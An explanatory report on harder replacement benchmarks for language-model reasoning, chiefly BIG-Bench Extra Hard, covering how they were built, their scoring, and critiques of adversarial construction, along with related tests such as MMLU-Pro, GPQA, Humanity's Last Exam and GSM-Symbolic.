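# Harder replacements for reasoning benchmarks, and the gap between general-purpose and reasoning-specialised models

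## What are a hard-variant benchmark and a reasoning-specialised model?

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Models have improved so fast that the best ones get nearly everything right on many tests only a few years old, and researchers can't use a test to rank models that all score alike on it. One common remedy is a hard variant, a new benchmark that uses harder questions to test the same skills as an established one. The best-known hard variant for reasoning is BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which Google researchers released in February 2025 to replace BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a 2022 test on which the best models had passed 90%.

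Scores fell sharply on BBEH, and they differed widely between general-purpose and reasoning-specialised models. The best general-purpose model, meaning one without special training to reason at length before answering, scored 9.8%. The best reasoning-specialised model, meaning one trained to write out its reasoning at length first, scored 44.8%.

### Scores, chance and saturation

Most reasoning benchmarks use questions whose answers a program can check, such as a multiple-choice letter or a number. The simplest summary is average accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Benchmarks with many tasks sometimes use harmonic mean accuracy instead, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the task scores. The lowest task scores pull this mean down strongly. If a model scores 90% on one task and 10% on another with the same number of questions,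 its average accuracy is 50% and its harmonic mean is 18%.

A raw score means little without the chance level, the score that random guessing would earn. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 on two BBH tasks, one with 187 questions on causal judgement and the other with 250 on formal fallacies. Guessing gets half of the questions right on average. Asked for an answer without explanation, the models scored between 62% and 70%. That is clearly better than guessing, but a model that could solve only 24% of the questions and guessed the rest would also score 62% on average. On tasks of this size, pure guessing has a standard deviation of three to four percentage points, so a small difference between two models on a single task may be luck.

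A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation. The top scores must be too close together to separate statistically, and they must be near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models cluster at a low score, the paper calls this stagnation, because a new kind of model may still break away from the cluster. The definition does not depend on human-level performance, since models can all pass the human score and still differ from one another. If the benchmark is valid, saturation means that models can now do the task.

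Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computing exp(−R²). A value near 1 means that the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks showed saturation.

However, the count depends on the formula treating a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which keeps very large tests from dominating the rest. For a test of 2,500 questions on which the best model scores 94% and the fifth best 91%, the formula counts 50 questions and gives an index of about 0.72, in the band for high saturation. If it counted all 2,500, the same three-point gap would equal four standard errors and the index would drop almost to zero. When Akhtar and colleagues reran their analysis with full question counts, the order of the benchmarks hardly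 changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band, and most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore a firmer finding than the claim that nearly half of them are saturated.

### From BIG-Bench to BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench (Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark) appeared in 2022. According to Pawitan and Holmes, 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks that they believed were beyond the language models of the time. The subjects include linguistics, childhood development, physics, software and film recommendations. The best models averaged less than 20 on a scale where 0 means poor performance and human experts would score near 100.

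An average human rater is much easier to beat than an expert. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, soon beat the average rater on 65% of the tasks, according to Synced's *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance* (2022). Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Google Research and Stanford built BBH from the tasks on which models still scored below the average rater.

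Suzgun's team selected the tasks partly for convenience. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), the team dropped tasks that had more than three subtasks, had fewer than 103 examples, lacked a human score, or needed scoring other than multiple choice or an exact match. The team also dropped every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater. The 23 remaining tasks include evaluating Boolean expressions, working out dates, sorting words, and judging which edit of a name is funny. "Hard" in the benchmark's name means only that models of 2022 scored below an average person on these tasks when they had to give the answer straight away.

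That last condition mattered a lot because there was already another way to prompt models. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to produce one by putting a few worked examples before the question. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example gave only an answer, but when the example included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

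The gains were larger on harder problems, which matters for hard variants. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that were difficult for the models, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. On single-step problems, it barely rose and sometimes fell. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more benefited. When Wei and colleagues had models give the answer before the steps, accuracy was about the same as with no steps.

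Suzgun's team tested models on BBH with and without a chain of thought in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Synced reported that, with a chain of thought, OpenAI's code model Codex beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks, InstructGPT (an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions) on 15, and PaLM on 10. The team had chosen the 23 tasks because no model had beaten the average human rater on them, so most of BBH no longer met that criterion by the time it was released.

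*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) later measured the effect across the whole of BBH, using OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with three examples from the same task in each prompt. The model scored 55% when it answered directly and 72% with a chain of thought, compared with a human average of 68%. Because the model was the same in both runs, the 17-point gain came from how it answered. When the three examples came from other tasks, the model scored 50% directly and 55% with a chain of thought, so the gain fell to 5 points.

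Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the worked examples for BBH with nonsensical steps that still ended in the right answer. Codex did nearly as well with these as with sound examples, and better than when it answered directly. They also found logical errors in at least three of the original hand-written examples, which Suzgun's team confirmed. The results from 2022 and 2023 are therefore good evidence that writing steps raises scores, but weaker evidence that the models were following the logic of the examples.

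BBH scores kept climbing. Li and colleagues reached 91% with GPT-4 by having it write its steps as program code and running the parts that could be executed. By early 2025 the leading models scored above 90%, so BBH no longer distinguished them well. To address this, BBEH keeps the 23 skills but replaces each task with a harder one.

### Training models to reason before they answer

Up to 2024, models mostly wrote a chain of thought when a user asked for one. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought without being asked. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes this to reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. OpenAI reported that o1 had learned in this way to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler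 ones, and change approach when the current one was failing.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its general-purpose model of the time. It used the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, as its main test of mathematics. The best models did too well on MATH and GSM8K, two standard sets of maths problems, for the scores to distinguish between them. With one attempt at each problem from the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 12% and o1 solved 74%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4o scored 88.0% and o1 scored 90.8%.

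The gap between GPT-4o and o1 was 62 points on the AIME but under three on MMLU. Part of the reason is that GPT-4o's MMLU score was already high enough to leave o1 little room for improvement. Hard variants are useful because a test near its ceiling can hide a large difference between models. But MMLU also draws more on knowledge than the AIME does, and a model gains less from working through steps when a question mainly tests whether it knows a fact. The scores alone therefore don't show whether a harder test reveals an existing gap or creates one by requiring more of what one kind of model does well.

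In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same type, and published the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a simple scoring system. For a maths problem, the model must put its final result in a set format, and a program compares it with the known answer. For a programming problem, a program runs the model's code against test cases. A minor rule also rewards the model for marking its reasoning as separate from its answer. The score does not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

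The clearest evidence that this training has an effect comes from R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek made by applying only reinforcement learning to an existing base model. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer, although no rule rewarded length. DeepSeek trained R1 in additional stages because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

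Most benchmarks also use a program to check final answers. A model like R1 has therefore had a lot of practice under conditions close to the test's, solving self-contained problems with one correct answer and as much room as it needs to find it. The BBEH questions are different, so this practice doesn't make its scores spurious, but they may not fully carry over to problems that no program can mark.

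Both kinds of model can write out steps. GPT-4o usually does so for a maths problem, but this report still counts it as a general-purpose model because nobody trained it specially to reason at length before answering. The two kinds became distinct in the autumn and winter of 2024–25, with the releases of o1 and R1. BBEH appeared a month after R1, when both kinds were in wide use and easy to compare. Its two headline figures are harmonic means over the 23 tasks, and a few tasks on which a model fails almost completely are enough to lower such a mean. The best general-purpose model's score of 9.8% therefore does not mean that it got only one question in ten right.

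The division between general-purpose and reasoning-specialised models soon became less clear, as developers began to combine the two in one product through a thinking mode. This setting makes a model reason at length before answering, and some models let the user switch it off. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, let users adjust how much reasoning it wrote. OpenAI called GPT-4.5, released the same month, its last model without a built-in chain of thought, and its successor GPT-5 chose between quick and extended reasoning according to the difficulty of the request. By late 2026 the leading models reason by default. A comparison like BBEH's in 2025 now usually means running one model with its thinking mode on and then off, where the model allows it.

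## How was BIG-Bench Extra Hard built?

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced BBH with *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* because models were scoring high on BBH and because they found faults in its questions.

Many of the questions were easy to guess. Eight of the 23 tasks had two possible answers, and another five had no more than five. Random guessing would therefore average at least 22% across all the tasks, even if it scored zero on the other ten. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists two options per question for Boolean Expressions and Causal Judgement, three for Disambiguation QA (which asks who or what a pronoun refers to) and six for Date Understanding.

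Some questions had shortcuts. In Geometric Shapes, a model reads drawing commands in SVG, a text format for images, and names the shape they draw. The command L draws a straight line, and the answer was a triangle whenever a question contained three L commands. A model could answer these questions correctly by counting the Ls, without working out what the drawing looked like.

The questions were also short, with an average input of 700 characters, or roughly 120 words. They needed only a few steps of reasoning, which had been enough to make them hard for the models of 2022.

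Kazemi and colleagues wanted to fix these faults but keep the features that had made BBH popular, its automatic marking and its coverage of many kinds of reasoning. They sorted the skills needed for BBH into 11 broad areas, including deduction, arithmetic, common sense, humour, and understanding of time, space and causes. They then listed 12 more skills to add, such as learning a new rule from the prompt, ignoring irrelevant information, and spotting mistakes in someone else's reasoning.

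### Revising tasks until two models scored below 70%

For each BBH task, the team wrote or found a harder task in the same area of reasoning. They then ran two reference models on the draft to check whether the questions were hard enough. If the questions were too easy, the team added another kind of difficulty or switched to a different task, and repeated the check until both models scored below 70%.

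The two reference models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, and Gemini Thinking Experimental, a reasoning-specialised model. The team started with the December 2024 version of the reasoning model and later switched to the January 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The team chose both models because they performed well and answered quickly, which helps when each of 23 tasks may need several drafts.

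The rule required both models to score below 70% on each task but set no minimum score, so the team could stop only when the stronger model did too. If the reasoning model was far ahead on a task, the team had to keep making the task harder even if the general-purpose model was already scoring close to zero. This may help explain why a few BBEH tasks were almost impossible for the general-purpose models of the time, including two on which GPT-4o got every question wrong. The finished benchmark was also much harder than the rule required, with the Gemini Thinking model averaging only 32.8%.

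The team mostly looked at the reference models' scores rather than how the models reached their answers, but Boolean Expressions was an exception. The BBH version asks for the truth value of expressions such as "(not True) or False", which is false. The team first tried much longer expressions, since more parts should mean more steps, but the reference model still got them right. When the researchers read its responses, they found that it was evaluating each expression with a short Python program, which can handle a hundred parts almost as easily as three.

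The team then replaced some of the words "True" and "False" with sentences with the same truth value, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." Python can't evaluate such sentences, so the model has to judge each one before combining them. The final version also includes mathematical statements, and random guessing scores 20% on it instead of 50%.

This fix closed the shortcut, but a model can now fail because it doesn't know a fact, even if its logic is sound. It can also still use Python for the last step, once it has judged each statement.

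Kazemi and colleagues credit earlier datasets for at least ten of the 23 tasks, including the sports questions, the cartoon captions and the puzzles about unfamiliar languages. They made some of these harder and took the hardest part of others. According to NYU's *BIG-bench Extra Hard Commonsense Tasks*, a web page about three of the tasks, the team wrote and vetted the problems. That fits Disambiguation QA, which the team created from scratch, but not every task.

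The finished benchmark has 4,520 questions, with 120 for Disambiguation QA and 200 for each of the other tasks. The team also released BBEH Mini for cheaper testing, with 20 randomly chosen questions from each task, or 460 in total.

### How the new tasks are harder

Several tasks require a model to learn a rule it can't have memorised. Multistep Arithmetic in BBH uses ordinary operations, while the BBEH version uses new ones defined in the question. In one sample question, a @ b equals (a − b) × b if another invented operation on a and b gives a result below 2, and (b − a) × a otherwise. Operators can also be combined, so that 3 \*+ 2 means (3 × 2) + 2. The model has to apply such rules throughout several long nested expressions, with some of the numbers written as words, and one mistake will usually make the final answer wrong.

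Hyperbaton tests adjective order. English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", and the BBH task only tested this usual order. The BBEH version uses an invented variant of English with a different order, which the model has to work out from examples and apply to other phrases, even though nearly all the English in its training data follows the usual order.

Other tasks hide a fairly simple problem in a lot of extra material. In Shuffled Objects, people make a series of swaps and the model has to work out who ends up with what. Kazemi and colleagues made this harder by adding swaps that cancel out. If Alice and Bob swap and later swap back, nothing has changed, but a model that follows the swaps in order has to record both correctly. In Zebra Puzzles, the model uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house and who owns which pet. The team added distracting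 clues, so the model also has to work out which ones matter.

Time Arithmetic chains several questions together, and only the last answer counts. In a sample question, Clara was born on 24 August 2015 and William on 20 May 2016, and the model has to calculate Clara's age in days when William was 326 days old. Clara is 270 days older, so the answer is 596. The model adds 3 to get 599, the number of days between two people's visits to a restaurant. The answer to a separate question gives the date of their first visit, and the model then has to work out when they will next go. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each of the three parts right would get only about 51% of the chains right.

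BBEH changes the Dyck Languages task from producing a solution to checking one. A Dyck language consists of strings of correctly nested brackets. The BBH task gives the model an unfinished string, such as `( < < > [ (`, and asks it to close the open brackets in the right order, here by adding `) ] > )`. In BBEH, the model reads a numbered list of steps for solving such a problem and has to find the first mistaken step.

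The humour task is hard even though it involves no new rule to learn and no long series of steps to follow. The model reads a description of a cartoon from *The New Yorker* and has to pick the funniest caption from a list. Kazemi and colleagues put one top-ranked caption among captions ranked 1000 to 1009 in the same contest. A low score is harder to interpret here than in arithmetic because people disagree about what is funny. Similar doubts apply to the tasks on sarcasm and causation.

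Some replacements are only loosely related to the originals. BBEH replaces BBH's Formal Fallacies, in which a model judges whether an argument is logically valid, with Zebra Puzzles. It replaces Salient Translation Errors, a task about mistakes in translations, with Linguini, in which a model infers the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. A lower score on BBEH than on BBH can therefore reflect a change in the skills tested as well as harder questions.

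### How much harder the benchmark became

The average input is about six times longer in BBEH than in BBH, and inputs grew on all but two tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses were longer on every BBEH task than on its BBH counterpart, and about seven times longer on average. Kazemi and colleagues treat response length as a rough measure of how much thinking a question needs, but a model that is stuck may also write a lot. On Shuffled Objects, for example, models ran out of usable length and their output broke down, so the team left that task out when it studied the effect of response length.

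Kazemi and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.2% on BBH and 23.9% on BBEH. Only a little of this drop is because BBEH answers are harder to guess, with random guessing scoring 8.4% on BBEH and at least 22% on BBH. A model that guessed whenever it didn't know the answer would need to know at most 81% of the answers to match the BBH score, and about 17% to match the BBEH score.

Scores fell less on some tasks. Disambiguation QA has longer and more difficult passages in BBEH, but Gemini 2.0 Flash still got 48.3% of the questions right. It also scored 52.0% on Causal Understanding and 59.5% on Movie Recommendation. A question writer can always make a counting task harder by adding objects to the list, but a question about a pronoun can probably only become so hard before it stops having a clear answer.

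The team calibrated the tasks on two Gemini models, but the questions were also hard for other companies' models. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high effort, scored above 70% on five of the 23 tasks, and DeepSeek R1 did so on three. No other model in the team's main comparison reached 70% on any task.

Inspect Evals' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a public implementation of the benchmark, includes GPT-4o results from August 2025. These were within five percentage points of the original scores on every task except Zebra Puzzles, where the difference was eight points. On BBEH Mini, GPT-4o scored 22.4%, compared with 23.5% originally.

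GPT-4o's headline score on the full benchmark changed more, rising from 6.0% to 7.9%. This score is a harmonic mean, which Kazemi and colleagues chose so that a model could not make up for failing some tasks by doing very well on others. Because zero has no reciprocal, they first add one percentage point to each task score. A task scored 0% then adds 1 to the sum of the reciprocals, a task scored 1% adds 1/2, and a task scored 49% adds 1/50.

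In the original test, GPT-4o's three lowest task scores made up about 70% of the sum. In the Inspect Evals test, it got four more of those tasks' 600 questions right, which was enough to account for the whole rise. The headline score is therefore very sensitive to luck when a model scores close to zero on some tasks. The construction rule allowed this because it set no minimum score.

### The case against building a test around a model's failures

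Adversarial construction means building a test from questions that a chosen model gets wrong, either by filtering existing questions or by asking people to write new ones. Four years before BBEH, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They pointed out that someone could build a test entirely from any imperfect model's mistakes.

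Bowman and Dahl objected that such a test can reward a model for being different from the chosen model without being better. Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a developer keeps only the 100 questions the first model got wrong, the first model will score 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally good. Bowman and Dahl also warned that filtering can remove skills essential to a task just because the chosen model has mastered them, so the test covers less of the ability it is supposed to measure.

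Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how filtering affects scores. They used 18 language models and four datasets, two of which test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on that model's internal representations of the questions. They removed the questions the classifiers usually got right, repeated the process several times, and tested all 18 models on what remained.

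The filtered tests were harder for nearly every model, and filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder. On one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, while random guessing would score about 33%. But the ranking of the models depended on which one the researchers used as the filter. A model that shared its pretrained base with the filter usually fell several places, and none rose.

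Part of the instability may be noise. Phang and colleagues note that once all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can change their order. But noise does not explain why models so consistently fell in the ranking when the filter came from the same base model as they did.

Filtering also favoured questions on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each question in the two sentence datasets, and they agreed less on the questions that survived a stronger filter. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A wrongly labelled question easily survives this kind of filter because a good model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

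The models in that study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but newer work has found similar problems. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, an image benchmark whose developers used the model CLIP ViT-L/14 to screen out easy pictures. That model ranked last of 103 models on the benchmark. For each of the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of mistakes were on pictures that appeared to be mislabeled.

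The choice of questions can also change a comparison on BBH. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) describes an analysis of models based on Llama and Qwen, two families of open models that were nearly tied. Researchers sorted the questions by two features that predicted which family would do better, and could then give either family a lead of six to eleven points on BBH and on MuSR, another reasoning benchmark.

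### How far the criticism applies to BBEH

Kazemi and colleagues call their method "semi-adversarial" and accept two of these criticisms. They agree that the choice of reference models biases the benchmark towards certain kinds of failure, giving Boolean Expressions as an example. If their reference model had not used Python, they might have only made the expressions longer, and the task would have been too easy for any model that did use it. They also say that comparing the reference models with other models on BBEH may be unfair.

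BIG-Bench Extra Hard argues that the bias is limited. The researchers used strong reference models and tried not to tailor the tasks too closely to those models' mistakes. They also expected the tasks to be hard for other models, because developers build and train reasoning models in similar ways. Models from other companies did score low, which supports that expectation but doesn't show that the tasks were equally unfair to all models.

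Wrong labels are probably less of a problem for BBEH than for a filtered dataset. The team revised whole tasks rather than selecting individual questions that the reference models got wrong, so mislabelled questions were not more likely to be kept. But wrong labels can still make a whole task seem hard. If much of a task's answer key is wrong or a matter of taste, even an excellent model will struggle to reach 70%, and the task will pass the difficulty check without requiring much reasoning. The check is therefore more convincing for tasks whose answers follow from stated rules, such as sorting words, than for humour or sarcasm.

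It is less clear whether BBEH is unfair to Gemini models. If the effect that Phang and colleagues found were strong here, Gemini 2.0 Flash should have scored poorly, because the Thinking model used in construction is from the same line. Yet its average accuracy of 23.9% was the highest of any general-purpose model, compared with 22.3% for GPT-4o. It might have led by more on a test built around other companies' models. A lead of less than two points is too small to settle which of the two reasons better, given how much the choice of questions can affect scores.

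Kazemi and colleagues expect the unfairness to disappear when newer versions of the reference models come out. That is plausible for versions built on a new base model, but versions trained from the same base could keep some of the old weaknesses.

The choice of Gemini models as references does not explain the gap between general-purpose and reasoning-specialised models. The team did not use OpenAI's GPT-4o or o3-mini as reference models, and GPT-4o had an average accuracy of 22.3% while o3-mini had 54.2%, a gap of 32 points. The gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, the best model of each kind, was 30 points.

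The 70% rule may still have affected the size of the gap. The team rejected or revised any draft if either reference model did well on it, which removed the easy problems that both kinds of model can solve. A draft could stay unchanged if the reasoning model scored 65% and the general-purpose model scored 5%. BBEH therefore measures the gap on problems selected for difficulty. The gap would probably be smaller on a mixture that included more of the easy reasoning problems people also give to models.

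## What other ways are there to make a reasoning benchmark harder?

Kazemi and colleagues made BBEH harder than BBH by replacing every task. Other developers vary in how much of an old test they keep. Some filter its questions, then add harder ones and more answer options. Some ask experts for new questions that current models can't answer. Others alter known problems so that memorised solutions fail, or write a program that generates puzzles of any size. How to interpret a low score depends on which parts of the test stayed the same.

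### Filtering an old test and adding answer options

By the middle of 2024, the leading models all scored between about 86% and 89% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. To build *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave MMLU's 13,937 questions to eight small open models and dropped every question that at least five of them got right. This removed 5,886 questions, or 42% of the test, including 57% of the history questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions.

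The team then added problems from a science website and from two existing collections, one about applying theorems and one from college science exams. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong answers to raise the number of options from four to ten. Experts removed faulty questions and options, which left MMLU-Pro with 12,032 questions, 83% of them with ten options. Random guessing scores about 11%, compared with 25% on MMLU.

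GPT-4o got the highest score in the first tests of MMLU-Pro, 72.6%, compared with 88.7% on MMLU. The extra answer options make guessing less useful, but that accounts for only about two points of the drop if GPT-4o guessed whenever it didn't know an answer. MMLU-Pro also separated models better. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by two points on MMLU and by nine on MMLU-Pro.

A chain of thought helped much more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. It raised GPT-4o's score from 53.5% to 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, but only from 87.2% to 88.7% on MMLU. GPT-4o's limited room for improvement on MMLU explains only part of this difference, because a chain of thought also removed a larger share of its errors on MMLU-Pro (41%, compared with 12% on MMLU). Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, had plenty of room to improve on both tests, yet a chain of thought raised its score by 3.9 points on MMLU-Pro and lowered it by 3.9 points on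 MMLU.

The mix of questions is a more likely cause. The filter removed many of MMLU's factual questions, where writing out steps helps little, and many of the new science problems need several steps of calculation. In engineering, 93% of the MMLU-Pro questions came from the science website. The extra options may also matter, because they make it harder for a model to reach the right answer by ruling out a few poor ones. The scores don't show how much each change contributed.

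MMLU-Pro still tests a lot of knowledge. Experts examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to miscalculation.

The main risk of adding options is that a new "wrong" answer may be right. Among the questions from MMLU alone, Wang and colleagues found 1,953 correct options that were marked wrong. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find suspicious options for the experts to check, so the test may still contain others that the model missed.

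Top models now score about 91% on MMLU-Pro, according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard page that also covers older tests. Artificial Analysis lists MMLU-Pro as a legacy evaluation in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its description of how it compares models. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) extends the test again by adding more plausible wrong options to MMLU-Pro questions. The paper uses the resulting benchmark, MMLU-Robust, to study how a model's internal state changes as questions get harder.

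### Asking experts for questions that models can't answer

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), other specialists in the same field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, although they spent more than half an hour on average and could use the web.

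The best-known part of the test is GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Its developers kept a question only if both specialists who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-specialists did not. They therefore selected questions by human performance rather than by which ones a model failed. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out, compared with 25% for random guessing.

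By April 2026, Codesota listed Gemini 3 Pro at 91.9% and six other models between 89% and 91.3%. A score near 90% on 198 questions has a standard error of about two points, so these differences are too small to establish which of the seven is best. Codesota lists the specialists' 65% alongside these scores, but that figure comes from the full set. Diamond includes only questions that both specialists answered correctly, so the comparison overstates the models' lead over specialists.

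Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), released by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in January 2025, used models to filter out easy questions. Contributors submitted questions from more than a hundred subjects, and several leading models tried each one. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse than chance. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports about 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000 passed this filter and went to human reviewers. The public test has 2,500 questions.

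The first models tested on HLE scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. Low scores were almost certain, because the developers had excluded questions that leading models of the time could answer. HLE also tests knowledge as well as reasoning. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, which is hard mainly because few people know the answer.

The filter also raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because such questions pass it easily. Suppose that one in twenty of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, and that all of these got past the models. They would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers, or 27%. Reviewers would then have to catch them, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't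 have to check its accuracy in full.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used its own AI agent and outside experts to audit 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of checked questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

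Phan and colleagues later had experts recheck the benchmark. The experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure for those three subjects rose to 25% when one expert's disagreement was enough to count an answer as disputed, so much of the difference from FutureHouse's estimate may come from how each team defined an error. The developers also started HLE-Rolling, a version they update as people report problems.

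*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger check from Alibaba, had experts review all 2,500 questions and compared the official answers with repeated attempts by several models. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. In one faulty question, a language model drafts text and a second copy of the same model accepts or rejects it. The official answer was that the expected acceptance rate is below 100%, because of small numerical differences between computer operations. In theory, an identical copy accepts every draft, so the team corrected the answer to exactly 100%.

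Many repairs changed only the written explanation, which has no effect on a model's score, so these counts do not mean that nearly three quarters of HLE's answers were wrong. The test results allow an estimate of how many text-only questions had their wording or answer changed by the team. On those questions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points. On all text-only questions, it rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, a gain of 10 points. If the gain came entirely from the changed questions, they made up about 26% of the text-only questions. The same calculation for the other six models in the comparison gives between 24% and 29%.

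The repairs didn't change the order of the seven models. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, rising from 40.4% to 48.2%, but its lead over GPT-5.2 fell from seven points to five. The errors in HLE therefore affected the models' scores more than their ranking. One reason for caution is that the team used models' answers to help find mistakes. Experts made the final decisions, but they were more likely to notice a wrong answer if models disagreed with it than if models made the same mistake.

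On 22 September 2026, HLE's developers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original HLE and GPQA Diamond as legacy evaluations. The rise from under 14% on the original HLE to 80% on HLE-Diamond overstates the models' progress, because HLE-Diamond is a different selection of questions and the original answer key lowered scores.

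### Altering problems that a model may remember

A model may have seen a public benchmark's questions and answers in its training data. Researchers can test for this by changing a problem just enough to make the old answer wrong. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) points out that many such tests don't try to make the problem much harder. If a model solves the original but fails a version that is no harder, it may have been relying on memory.

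In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school maths problems from GSM8K into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They set conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a total to divide evenly among several people. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them.

Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores across the tests were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw these gaps as a sign of fragile reasoning, but luck could explain much of them. If a model has an 85% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its best and worst scores over 50 such tests will typically be about 16 points apart.

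A stronger finding is that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original 100 questions than they typically did on the altered ones, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. The models may have seen the originals during training. The original numbers might also happen to be slightly easier, which would affect all the models alike. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Both explanations predict this, because a new name changes neither the remembered answer nor the arithmetic.

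The team made some problems harder by adding conditions, and accuracy fell with each added condition. One original problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. A harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. An even harder one keeps that rate and takes 25% off any bill above $10, which makes the answer $18.

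Another version, GSM-NoOp, adds a detail that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis in total, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini. A person who expects every number in a school problem to matter might make the same mistake, but these models made such mistakes often.

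Mirzadeh and colleagues' results are good evidence that many models of 2024 were easy to mislead, but they don't support the paper's broader suggestion that language models could not do genuine logical reasoning. Even a test that changes only the numbers in a problem cannot show whether a model that passes has understood the problem or learned a procedure for problems of that type.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made problems harder by changing the method needed to solve them. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems for American high-school students, and had 12 PhD students write two versions of each, both with a new answer. The simple version can be solved in the same way as the original. The hard version looks almost the same but needs a different and usually more difficult method.

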